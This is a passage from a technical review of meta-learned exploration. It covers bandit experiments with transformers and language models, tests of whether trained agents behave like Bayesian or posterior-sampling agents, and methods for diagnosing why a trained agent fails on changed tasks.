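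$$R_T^{\text{dyn}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu_t^*-\mu_{a_t,t}\right).$$

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer designed for changing bandits can achieve the slowest possible growth in this regret, proportional to $T^{2/3}$ when the total change is limited. The average loss per pull then shrinks as the task gets longer. The proof concerns transformers trained for changing rewards, so it does not cover networks trained on fixed ones.

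A large language model has also recovered from a kind of change it had trained on. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid with hidden holes and gets a reward only at the goal. The map changed every 20 to 40 episodes in the training data, and the test changed it without warning after 30. The model's reward, averaged over 50 trials, dropped after the change and then rose almost to its previous level. Since 30 is in the middle of the training range, the test doesn't show how the model would cope if the map changed every 5 episodes, or after 200.

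The model also needed help to explore. For the first 20 episodes of each test, the researchers replaced its actions with random ones, starting with all of them and gradually reducing the share to zero. Without this, the model tended to settle on poor routes. Even with it, in most failures on new maps the model avoided the holes but walked in a loop until it ran out of steps, and never explored the rest of the map. Rentschler and Roberts suspect this happened partly because of how rewards were distributed across the training histories. Those histories mixed successful and failed episodes at random, whereas a new test begins with a long run of failures.

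## Language models trained to explore

A large language model can play a bandit without being trained to do so. A researcher lists the arms and the results so far in a prompt, and the model replies with its next pull. Its weights come mainly from training to predict text, so how it explores depends on that text and the wording of the prompt. It becomes a meta-learned agent when researchers train it further on many bandits and then freeze its weights. The results in its prompt then serve as its memory.

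Prompted models have often explored poorly. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that many of them abandoned the best arm early, although GPT-4 did better with certain prompts. Chen and colleagues report that *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) again found short-sighted, greedy choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents delegated work to one of two peers for 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the agents tended to commit to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

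The names of a bandit's arms can matter as much as their rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compared helpful names with misleading ones. With three arms in a scenario about clothing, OLMo-3.1-32B had a normalised regret of 0 with helpful names and 1 with misleading ones. It had tried only one arm after nine turns in both cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the arms in both cases, and misleading names raised its regret only from 0.15 to 0.22. A prompted model's choices can therefore depend on assumptions it did not learn from bandit tasks.

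### Four ways to train the same model

Chen and colleagues released their study in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. They trained two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandit tasks lasting 50 pulls. In one training set, the arms' mean rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each arm's rewards had a variance of 1. In the other, each reward was 1 or 0, and the arms' probabilities of giving a 1 were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

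The prompt gave the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, and asked the model to reason before choosing. It did not give the length of the task, so only training could fit the model's exploration to 50 pulls. The researchers trained separate copies in four ways:

- *Supervised imitation.* The model learned to reproduce about 32,000 worked examples that calculated every arm's UCB score and chose the highest.
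- *Raw reward.* Reinforcement learning used the bandit's own payouts.
- *Regret-based reward.* Each pull earned 1 for the best arm, 0 for the worst, and a proportionate amount for the others. The training program calculated this from the true means, which removed the luck of individual payouts.
- *Matching UCB.* Each pull earned 1 if UCB would have chosen the same arm in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The model was free to reason its way there however it liked.

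These rewards don't all have the same best policy. With the raw and regret-based rewards, training discounted rewards by a further 5% for each later pull, so all later rewards together counted for at most 19 times as much as the current one, however long the task. Chen and colleagues argue that the regret-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. Subtracting a fixed amount in each bandit does leave it unchanged, but the reward also divides by the gap between the best and worst arms. This gives bandits with nearly equal arms as much weight as those with large differences, which can change which policy does best on average. When the model was trained to match UCB, later rewards didn't count at all, so any incentive to explore had to come from UCB's choices.

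The researchers then ran the frozen models on 64 new bandits for 300 pulls, six times the training length. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models trained and tested on continuous rewards. The last column shows how often the agent had abandoned the best arm for good by step 150.

| Agent | Average reward | Pulls of the best arm | Greedy choices | Suffix failures at step 150 |
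|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Supervised imitation | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Raw reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0% |

Every kind of training raised the average reward. The model that learned to match UCB slightly outscored UCB itself, but it had suffix failures in six of 64 episodes (9.4%), compared with three of 64 (4.7%) for UCB. If both had the same true failure rate, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time. The pre-trained model had no suffix failures, and chance would produce a gap like that between it and the UCB-trained model only about 3% of the time.

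The 3-billion-parameter model trained to match UCB had suffix failures in 11 of 64 episodes, which fits the same pattern. But its pre-trained version already had them in eight episodes and was already greedy, choosing the arm with the highest average reward in 86% of the first 50 pulls. The larger pre-trained model did so in only 49%. So not all prompted models are greedy, and training can make a model greedier or start with one that is already greedy.

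The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model had no suffix failures because it kept returning to arms that looked worse, not because it explored well. It pulled the best arm less often than any other agent in the table. Thompson sampling is a better comparison because it also had no suffix failures, and its average reward was only 0.05 lower than that of the best trained models.

Averaging hides how the trained models' episodes differed. Chen and colleagues found that the pre-trained model's share of best-arm pulls clustered around a middle value, whereas the trained models pulled the best arm either almost always or very rarely. In five of the six failed episodes, the model that matched UCB last pulled the best arm before step 50. It therefore made most of these mistakes within its training length and never corrected them in the 250 additional pulls of the longer test.

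### A bonus that stops growing

In the version of UCB that Chen and colleagues used, the bonus for arm $a$ is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm by step $t$. The teacher used $C=0.5$. The model that trained to match this teacher on continuous rewards came to write a different bonus in 98% of its reasoning:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(N_t(a)+1\right)}{N_t(a)}}.$$

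The learned bonus no longer includes the step number. It depends only on how many times the agent has pulled the arm, so it stays the same until the agent pulls it again. If the agent pulls an arm twice and never again, with $C=0.5$, the learned bonus stays at 0.37 for the rest of the task, while UCB's bonus is 0.70 at step 50 and 0.84 at step 300.

Suppose one of two arms trails the other by 0.5 in average reward after two pulls. Under the learned formula, its score is 0.13 below the leading arm's average, so the agent never tries it again unless that average falls. Under UCB, the agent tries it again at about step 35 and, if it still trails by 0.5, at about steps 92 and 216.

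A single unlucky reward can make the agent abandon the better arm. Suppose the agent already knows that one arm averages 0, and then tries another whose true average is 0.5. With $C=0.5$, the learned bonus after one pull is 0.42, so the agent never pulls the better arm again if its first reward is below −0.42. With the noise in these bandits, that happens 18% of the time.

These figures depend on $C$, and the model didn't reliably use its teacher's value. In an example from Chen and colleagues, after 68 pulls, the model set $C=1$ but left out the square root when it calculated the bonus for an arm with two pulls. It got 0.55 instead of the 0.74 its own formula gives, while the teacher's formula gives 0.73. With $C=1$ and correct arithmetic, the model would return to an arm that trailed by 0.5 after two pulls once it had pulled the leading arm about 75 times, but it would never return to one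 that trailed by 0.8. UCB would return to that arm, but only at about step 385, so it can also have suffix failures in a 300-pull test. Unlike UCB's failures, the learned formula's can persist however long the task runs.

The formula also only approximates the model's behavior. When the model's choice differed from the formula's, the model chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time. The version trained on win-or-lose rewards learned a different bonus, $C/\sqrt{N_t(a)}$, which also stays fixed for an arm until the agent chooses that arm again.

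Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. First, UCB chooses the arm with the highest average in 83% of the first 50 pulls, so a model can earn most of the imitation reward by being greedy. Second, training may have discouraged the correct formula because the model made arithmetic mistakes when using it early in training. In one early example, the model correctly added up 21 pulls but then calculated a bonus of 0.96 instead of 1.23. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed the pulls of each arm but not their total, which the learned formula doesn't need.

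### Better on average, less safe

The training transferred well to several changes in the task. Models trained on continuous rewards remained competitive on win-or-lose rewards, and the reverse was often true. With ten arms instead of five, the trained models still performed well, while the pre-trained model stopped improving early and stayed with a poor arm. The trained models also did well when the researchers tripled the variance of both the rewards and the arms' means, which makes all the numbers larger but doesn't make the best arm harder to find.

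It failed when the only change was that rewards became noisier relative to the differences between arms. In the hardest such test, the arms' mean rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the rewards had a variance of 5. By a rough calculation, telling two typical arms apart in that test takes about 60 times as many pulls as in training. Greedy habits that had worked with clearer rewards did poorly, and the model trained on raw reward gained a slight advantage.

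Supervised imitation had a separate weakness. Models trained this way on win-or-lose bandits had no training examples with negative rewards, and they made mistakes when adding negative numbers. They also often failed to choose the arm they had just scored highest. In one test with continuous rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model chose a different arm 78% of the time. Lowering all the means by 1 increased this to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. Unlike the model that matched UCB, which had changed the exploration rule, this model had the right rule but misread its inputs.

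The altered rule does at least as well as UCB on total reward over many bandits of up to 300 pulls, but its roughly one-in-ten chance of settling permanently on a worse arm may be too high for someone with a single long task. If a failed episode loses 0.5 on every pull, a 9.4% failure rate lowers the average reward by 0.047 per pull however long the task lasts, while the average loss from UCB's occasional tests shrinks as the task gets longer. The trained model's lead of 0.01 at 300 pulls could therefore become a deficit in longer tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not run. They also kept the version of each model with the lowest regret during training, which may have favoured greedier versions.

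Other training objectives may do better. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to maximise reward across several episodes, so that information from an early attempt could help in a later one. They report that these models explored more and did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

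### When the hidden number keeps recurring

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a simpler test of whether an agent notices that its usual way of searching has become unnecessary, which a bandit test can't easily show. The agent plays ten games in a row, and in each it has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000. After every guess, it learns whether the number is higher or lower. Binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range, needs at most ten guesses per game. In one version, all ten numbers come from the same set of three, so an agent that notices this can stop searching the whole range.

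The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without training them for the task, with five sequences of games per setting. These are the guesses that two of the models needed in one sequence, when the prompt didn't mention a pattern:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number | 781 | 592 | 926 | 592 | 926 | 592 | 926 | 926 | 592 | 781 |
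| GPT-4o | 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The first three numbers give no reason to abandon binary search. The next two repeat earlier ones, which would happen about once in 110,000 sequences if the numbers were random. From game 6 on, an agent could guess 781 first and then, if necessary, whichever of the other two numbers lay in the right direction. This would take nine guesses over the last five games. GPT-4o took 39 and Claude took 41, because both started again with binary search.

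Mittal and colleagues argue that real tasks contain many regularities nobody states, in response to the objection that an agent shouldn't assume a pattern nobody mentioned. Checking for a pattern here by opening with 781 instead of the middle of the range also adds only about 0.3 guesses on average if the numbers are random.

A hint didn't reliably help. When the prompt said that the numbers might follow a pattern, GPT-4o still took 41 guesses over the last five games of the same sequence. In another test with a hint, Gemini had to find a number between 365 and 10,365. By the tenth game its reasoning included the range of the earlier numbers, 1,461 to 2,278, but its first guess was 5,365, the middle of the full range. In some other settings, describing the pattern outright made results worse, for example when a model searched the wrong part of the range.

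These failures look small in the scores because each guess lowers the score by only 0.02, and the maximum is 1 per game. GPT-4o scored a total of 8.42 over its ten games without a hint. It would have scored 9.02 if it had switched strategy at game 6.

Mittal and colleagues did train one model, Qwen3-8B. One copy trained on single games, and another on sequences of ten games with a reward for the whole sequence. The second copy followed the procedure that Duan's group had used for repeated runs through a maze, with text in place of a recurrent memory. The prompts hinted at a pattern in both training and testing. The table averages over three kinds of pattern from the training set:

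| Qwen3-8B | Total over ten games | Reward in first game | Reward in last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 2.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Trained on single games | 3.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Trained on sequences | 5.78 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

(The first-game rewards are calculated from the reported last-game rewards and percentage changes.) Both trained copies started at about the same level, but only the one trained on sequences improved from game to game. The other was trained on single games, so it was never rewarded for using an earlier one. All three totals are low because this small model often failed to find the number. Its best total is below what GPT-4o earned with plain binary search, though the mix of patterns was different.

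The copy trained on sequences also did well on a pattern it had not trained on, in which all the numbers fell within a range of 100. It earned 6.11, compared with 4.03 for the copy trained on single games. Transfer from other games was weaker. A model trained on sequences of Hangman, word puzzles and a candidate-selection game earned 3.57 at number guessing, compared with 2.97 without training, but its reward fell by 9% from the first game to the last. It had become somewhat better at finding a number but had not learned to take advantage of recurring numbers.

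The researchers tested whether the sequence-trained copy was better at gathering information or at using it. They let one copy play the first few games, then gave its history to the other. With the same history, the copy trained on sequences earned 13 to 30% more over the remaining games than the copy trained on single games. Starting from a history gathered by the sequence-trained copy, rather than by the other copy, raised earnings by only 1 to 17%. This smaller gain is plausible for this game, since any agent that finds the number learns what it needs to know. In Hangman, which copy gathered the history mattered more than which copy used it.

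### Gathering evidence and using it in newer models

Extended reasoning improves how language models use evidence more than how they collect it. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models four buttons. One shows red with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.5. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the odd one out. The presses earn no reward, so this isn't a standard bandit task, but it lets the researchers separate losses due to poor use of evidence from losses due to poor collection. They measure the first by comparing a player's answers with the best answers its own evidence allows, and the second by comparing that evidence with what an ideal player would have collected.

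The ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games, while people and the best language models average about 61%. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor answers by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models used their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model still chose its presses less well.

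*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) tested several newer models on a simulated laboratory search. An agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. It can use each measurement to try a new candidate or to re-test a promising one, which is useful because the results are noisy. Only the true value of its final pick counts. At most 7% of candidates work, and the environment rejects requests to measure the rest. The models had no tools and no training for the task, and ran with reasoning off or minimal. The paper compared them with simple scripted rules on a generated set of candidates and on real data for the protein GB1. The best candidate in each set has a value of 8.76.

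| Agent | Re-tests, generated set | Final pick, generated set | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

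The scripted rule in the table tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. The researchers chose that number after the runs, separately for each set, and gave the models no such tuning. On the generated set, every model made a worse final pick than the rule, by at most 0.25. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rule on GB1, but Karim and Keon consider this lead uncertain.

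Some models re-tested candidates too much, and one re-tested too little. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent most of their budget re-measuring candidates, and still re-tested heavily when the readings were exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro often relied on a single reading, and lost more than the rule did by picking the wrong candidate from those it had measured.

The models in the first group had apparently run out of new candidates to propose, so noise alone can't explain why they re-tested so much. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the share of re-tests in all three models, and on GB1 it brought the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 much closer to the rule's. A running summary of their readings, or a description of how the candidates were related, changed the share by at most five percentage points. A test on a five-armed bandit would not have revealed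 this problem, because the prompt there already lists every option.

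## Working out what the agent assumes

Suppose a network trains on the medium set of two-armed tasks, in which one arm pays with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. It then meets a task in which the left arm pays with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.9. In some runs it pulls the left arm a hundred times and never tries the right one. At least four faults could produce this record, and more than one may be present:

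| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mistaken prior.* The network draws sound conclusions from its rewards but assumes that the payouts are still 0.75 and 0.25. | Run the old reference policy on the new task. | The network makes the same choices as that policy, including the same mistakes. |
| *Fixed routine.* The network follows a pattern that suited the old tasks and ignores its rewards. | Swap the rewards that the network receives. | Its choices stay the same. |
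| *Unfamiliar inputs.* The new task produces inputs unlike any in training, and the network responds to them arbitrarily. | Change the task's structure but keep the inputs in the familiar range. | The failure disappears. |
| *Failed training.* The network never learned to explore well, even on the old tasks. | Compare random seeds and stages of training on the old tasks. | Networks differ from one another or fall short of the old reference policy. |

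### Running the tests

The old reference policy counts points for each arm and pulls the one that is ahead. If it starts on the left and returns there whenever the arms are tied, it doesn't try the right arm in the first 20 pulls in 37% of runs on the new task. On training tasks where the left arm is worse, this happens in only 0.2% of runs. A network with a mistaken prior and the same way of breaking ties should fail at about the same rates.

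Other rules might fail at similar rates, so comparing individual choices is better. If the left arm has produced four wins in its first six pulls, it is two points ahead, and the reference policy switches to the right arm after exactly three more losses in a row. A rule that leaves an arm after any loss would switch after one, and a fixed routine would never switch. The comparison should leave out ties, because either choice is optimal in a tie.

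For the reward swap, a researcher feeds the network every win as a loss and every loss as a win. The left arm then appears to win 40% of the time and the right arm 10%. The reference policy repeatedly leaves the left arm, and over a long task it gives the right arm 20% of its pulls. A fixed routine stays on the left as before. The swap should start with the first pull, because a finished history edited afterwards would contain pulls that the network would not have made after such rewards, which makes the input unfamiliar.

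A network can also use its rewards at one point and ignore them at another. When Wang and colleagues cut off the rewards, their network's performance fell to chance, so it was not following an entirely fixed routine. But in their eleven-armed task, a network could use the pointer's reward to choose an arm and then pull that arm four times regardless of the rewards it gave. One way to test for this habit would be to show the network a reward of 1 instead of 5 after its second pull. But that reward never followed a correct use of the pointer in training, so a network that kept pulling the same arm might be following a routine or responding poorly to an unfamiliar input.

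A researcher learns nothing from swapping rewards if the agent never explores. In the noise-free bandit with 13 pulls and $\sigma_p=1$, both the best policy and a network that ignores evidence always take the safe arm and receive only zeros. To distinguish them, a researcher can force the network to pull the uncertain arm first and show it a reward of 0.5. An agent that reasons well should then stay with that arm for the other 12 pulls.

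Each input in the new two-armed task also occurred in training, since the rewards are still 0 or 1, but the history as a whole becomes less familiar as the task goes on. An arm that gives a reward with probability 0.75 gives 12 or fewer rewards in 20 pulls about 10% of the time, so a left arm that gave 12 in 20 looks ordinary. It gives 60 or fewer in 100 pulls only 0.07% of the time. If the network shows the predicted failure within the first 20 pulls, an unfamiliar history isn't needed to explain it, but it becomes a more likely cause if the network explores normally at first and fails only late in the task.

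If the network fails because it has not yet learned to explore, more training may improve its results on both the old and new tasks. But if it fails because it is approaching the old reference policy, more training may make it worse on the new task, since an untrained network that picks arms at random will at least try the right arm.

Differences between seeds also need to be checked on both the old and new tasks. If networks behave differently on the old tasks, as Lange and Sprekeler's did near the border, they can't all have learned the best policy unless several policies are equally good. If they behave the same on the old tasks and differ only on the new one, they may have learned different rules that produce the same behavior in training, such as "wait for a reward of 5" and "stop at any reward above 1".

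### Why training should produce a Bayesian agent

A mistaken prior predicts an agent's errors in more detail than the other explanations do, so it matters whether trained networks behave like Bayesian agents. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why we should expect them to.

Their simplest case is a network that predicts coin tosses. Before each training sequence, the program picks the coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides it from the network. Of the sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails, 60% continue with heads, because coins biased towards heads produce this beginning more often. The network therefore minimises its average penalty by predicting heads with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, although nobody programmed the network to use it.

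In general, after a history $H_t$, the next observation $x$ appears in the training data with probability

$$P(x\mid H_t)=\sum_m p(m\mid H_t)\,P(x\mid m,H_t),$$

where $p(m\mid H_t)$ is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to task $m$. The data already follow the Bayesian prediction, and the network only has to fit them. The same holds for rewards. Among the training tasks that produce a given history, the average later reward after each action is the one a Bayesian agent would expect. Training an agent that acts is harder, though, because its actions affect which histories occur, and its policy is still changing.

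The argument requires that the network can represent the Bayesian solution, that training covers enough tasks, and that training reaches the best set of weights. Ortega and colleagues call the last condition "a very strong assumption". *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also requires an expressive enough network and full convergence.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on 14 tasks simple enough to have known solutions. The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task. In ten of the tasks, the networks predicted the next observation. In the other four, they played a two-armed bandit for 20 pulls, and the researchers compared them with an agent that followed the Gittins index.

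The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian agents. The ten training runs differed at first, then converged on the same behaviour. For the bandits, the researchers compared expected rewards because several policies can be optimal. This comparison would not show differences in choices that leave the expected reward unchanged.

They also compared the networks' memories with those of the Bayesian agents. In a win-or-lose bandit, a Bayesian agent only needs a tally of wins and losses for each arm. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into that tally. When the Bayesian agent acted on the translated tally, its outputs closely matched the original network's. Translating the tally back into the network's memory did not always work. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks stored more than they needed, for example by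 remembering heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different histories when only the totals matter.

A tally that can be read from the network's memory is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks, the researchers could often read the tally about as well before training, probably because even a random network's activity carries traces of everything it has received. The match in outputs is stronger evidence that training produced something close to a Bayesian agent.

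### How far the match extends

Mikulik and colleagues tested the networks on new tasks from the training distributions. The only extension they show is from 20 steps to 30. Their results therefore support the Bayesian account on the kinds of tasks used in training, but provide little evidence about what happens when payouts, links between arms or rewards change.

Ortega and colleagues warn that when a combination of input and memory never occurred in training, the result depends on how the network generalises, especially on longer sequences. Histories that are rare in training cause a similar problem. Suppose a history occurs in one training task out of 100,000, each task has 100 pulls, and no pull earns more than 1. Even if the network loses all its remaining reward after that history, its average reward per task falls by at most 0.001, so the outer loop does very little to correct the mistake.

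How common a history was in training therefore matters more than whether the task is new. For example, suppose a network was trained on two independent arms whose payouts were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If all the new tasks have two good arms, their histories will still be familiar, and the network should behave like a Bayesian agent with the old prior. A network trained on the medium set should also behave this way early in the task with payouts of 0.6 and 0.9, but less reliably later.

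Even a perfect Bayesian agent does not necessarily become cautious when the task is unfamiliar. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning they act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty they faced.

### Testing transformers for posterior sampling

In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, put a related claim about transformers to a stricter test. In theory, an ideally trained decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, is a posterior sampler, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, as Thompson sampling does. The researchers tested two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet in their bandits:

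- *Sufficient-statistic invariance.* Two histories with the same number of pulls and the same total reward for each arm must lead to the same choice probabilities.
- *The martingale property.* Suppose the transformer now chooses arm 2 with probability 0.3. If it generates many possible continuations of the task from its own predictions, its probability of choosing arm 2 after them must still average 0.3.

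Each test of the first condition changed 5,000 histories without changing any arm's total, then compared the transformer's choice probabilities before and after the change. The change either sorted a history's steps from lowest to highest reward or replaced each arm's rewards with the arm's average plus random noise that cancelled out. The standard DPT failed all 56 tests, which covered three kinds of bandit and histories of 25 to 500 steps. The largest p-value was about 0.0002.

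The standard DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it can't generate the continuations that the second condition needs. The researchers therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next choice and reward in records of Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every test of both conditions, and GDPT passed only two, both of the second condition. Yet GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards, so similar regret doesn't prove that an agent is a posterior sampler.

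These rejections don't show how far the transformers were from posterior sampling. With 5,000 histories and five arms, an average shift of 0.005 in one arm's probability is enough for rejection if the shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 across histories. The smallest p-values, below $10^{-300}$, imply a very consistent shift, averaging at least about half a standard deviation for some combination of the arms, but that could still be only about 0.005 if the standard deviation is 0.01.

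The tests of the first condition also gave the transformers unfamiliar inputs. A training history would almost never run from the lowest reward to the highest. In the bandits with normally distributed rewards, the replacement noise was nearly twice as large as the noise in training. An exact posterior sampler would ignore both changes, but a network that had learned to approximate one on ordinary histories might not. The researchers ruled out sensitivity to order as the main cause by building versions of DPT and DPT′ that ignore the order of the steps. Both versions still failed when rewards were replaced, and the DPT′ version also still failed the martingale tests.

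The martingale results for DPT′ have another problem, because even an ideal version could fail. Suppose arm A always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and arm B always pays 0.5, so A is the best arm with probability 0.5. If DPT′ learns exactly what its training labels describe, half its continuations will show A paying 1 and half will show B paying 0.5. None will show A paying 0, because A would not be the best arm in that case. The probability of choosing A rises to 1 after the first kind of continuation and stays at 0.5 after the second, so the average rises to 0.75 instead of staying at 0.5. GDPT avoids this bias by predicting the next step instead of the best arm's reward, so its failures are better evidence.

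An agent can also fail these tests and still explore well. Ortega and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal for reward, and the best explorer can fail the martingale test. In the noise-free bandit with 100 pulls and $\sigma_p=1$, the best policy always starts with the uncertain arm but stays with it in only 16% of tasks. Its probability of choosing that arm therefore falls from 1 to an average of 0.16.

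Mikulik and colleagues' results are compatible with the October tests by Chen, Du and colleagues. Mikulik's group trained recurrent networks on reward and found small differences from the best policy. Chen and Du's group trained transformers on recorded histories and tested for any consistent difference from a posterior sampler. They did not test changed tasks, so we can't tell from their results which fault would cause a failure there. But the results do show that an agent's regret is not enough to establish the Bayesian account, even on familiar tasks.

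### Matching choices to candidate rules

Testing which of several rules best predicts the agent's choices is more useful for diagnosis. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) does this with transformers that gather evidence before answering a question with four possible answers. The agent can consult six tools, whose reliability and cost appear in the prompt, and can stop at any time to answer. The reward for a correct answer falls slightly as the total cost of the tools used rises.

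One candidate rule plans all the remaining queries, which is optimal here. Another is the knowledge gradient, which judges each query as if it were the last. On a sample of 256 tasks, the full planner earned 0.770 on average and the knowledge gradient 0.716. Wu and colleagues didn't rely on such averages to tell the rules apart. Before examining the trained networks, they chose 1,024 histories on which the two rules clearly disagreed. They then recorded which rule each network agreed with, averaging over five training runs:

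| Training | Agrees with full planner | Agrees with knowledge gradient | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Reward for immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Step-by-step reward that keeps the same best actions | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of the full planner | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The networks trained on the same kind of task but with different rewards, and they learned to explore differently. When the researchers gave each action more credit for later progress, the networks' choices moved from the knowledge gradient towards the full planner. The researchers could decode the networks' current beliefs about the answer with similar accuracy whichever reward they used. A short-sighted search can therefore come from a short-sighted way of choosing, even when the network's beliefs are accurate. Testing for a mistaken prior requires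 calculating the old reference policy for the reward used in training.

The method can only compare rules that someone thought to include. A planner that looked two queries ahead predicted the choices of the network trained on final answers almost as well as the full planner did. Their average distances from the network differed by only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues say that finding the closest rule doesn't identify a unique algorithm inside the network.

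In a repeat of the experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the link between reward and strategy persisted when the tool descriptions were reworded. When the descriptions were shuffled, the model's returns collapsed and its choices no longer resembled either rule. Like a reward swap, shuffling tests whether the model follows a fixed routine, because such a model would keep making the same choices. The result shows that the model used the descriptions, but not how it would respond to rewards that contradicted them.

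For the two-armed bandit network described at the start, a researcher could choose histories after which the old reference policy, the best policy for the new tasks and a few simple routines would take different actions. The histories should be ones the network could have produced itself, and the researcher should choose them before seeing its responses.

### Whether exploration shows an objective

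An agent is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense only if it runs a search guided by an objective represented inside its network. Continuing to explore after exploring stops being useful is not enough to make it one, though it can make the agent look as though it values information for its own sake.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, from August 2025, shows that exploration can arise without a reward for exploring. Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.2 3B to estimate the value of each action. They gave no bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and varied how long tasks lasted and how much history the model received. On three-armed bandits, with rewards rescaled so that random choice earns 0 and always choosing the best arm earns 1, the results were:

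| Average episodes per task | Thompson sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

The agent did better when tasks lasted longer, because it had more time to use what it learned. With tasks averaging 30 episodes, cutting its history from 1,024 tokens (the units of text it reads) to 32 reduced its score from 0.704 to −0.052. These results show that the agent needs recurring tasks and memory to do well. They are less direct evidence about exploration, because the researchers judged it mainly by total reward.

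The model still explored in bandits when training gave no weight to later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest this happened because the transformer's value estimates vary as if drawn from a range of plausible rewards, so choosing the highest estimate resembles Thompson sampling. They call this "pseudo-Thompson sampling" and say they have not established it theoretically.

An agent can appear to explore without placing any value on information. Suppose payout probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an untried arm has an expected payout of 0.5. If the agent tries one arm and loses, Bayes' rule lowers its estimate for that arm to one third. If it cares only about the next reward, it will then try another arm.

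Giving weight to later episodes did help in the grid game Frozen Lake, where the model scored 0.670 with that weight and 0.408 without it. Planning for later reward can therefore help an agent explore, but exploration alone is not evidence that the agent plans, let alone that information has become its goal.

Even perfect exploration doesn't show that a network searches through plans. Ortega and colleagues describe the trained network's Bayesian calculation as amortised, meaning that training in effect does the calculation in advance and stores the result in the weights. A network could turn a tally of wins and losses into the Gittins policy's choice without comparing any plans, and it would act exactly like an agent that did compare them.

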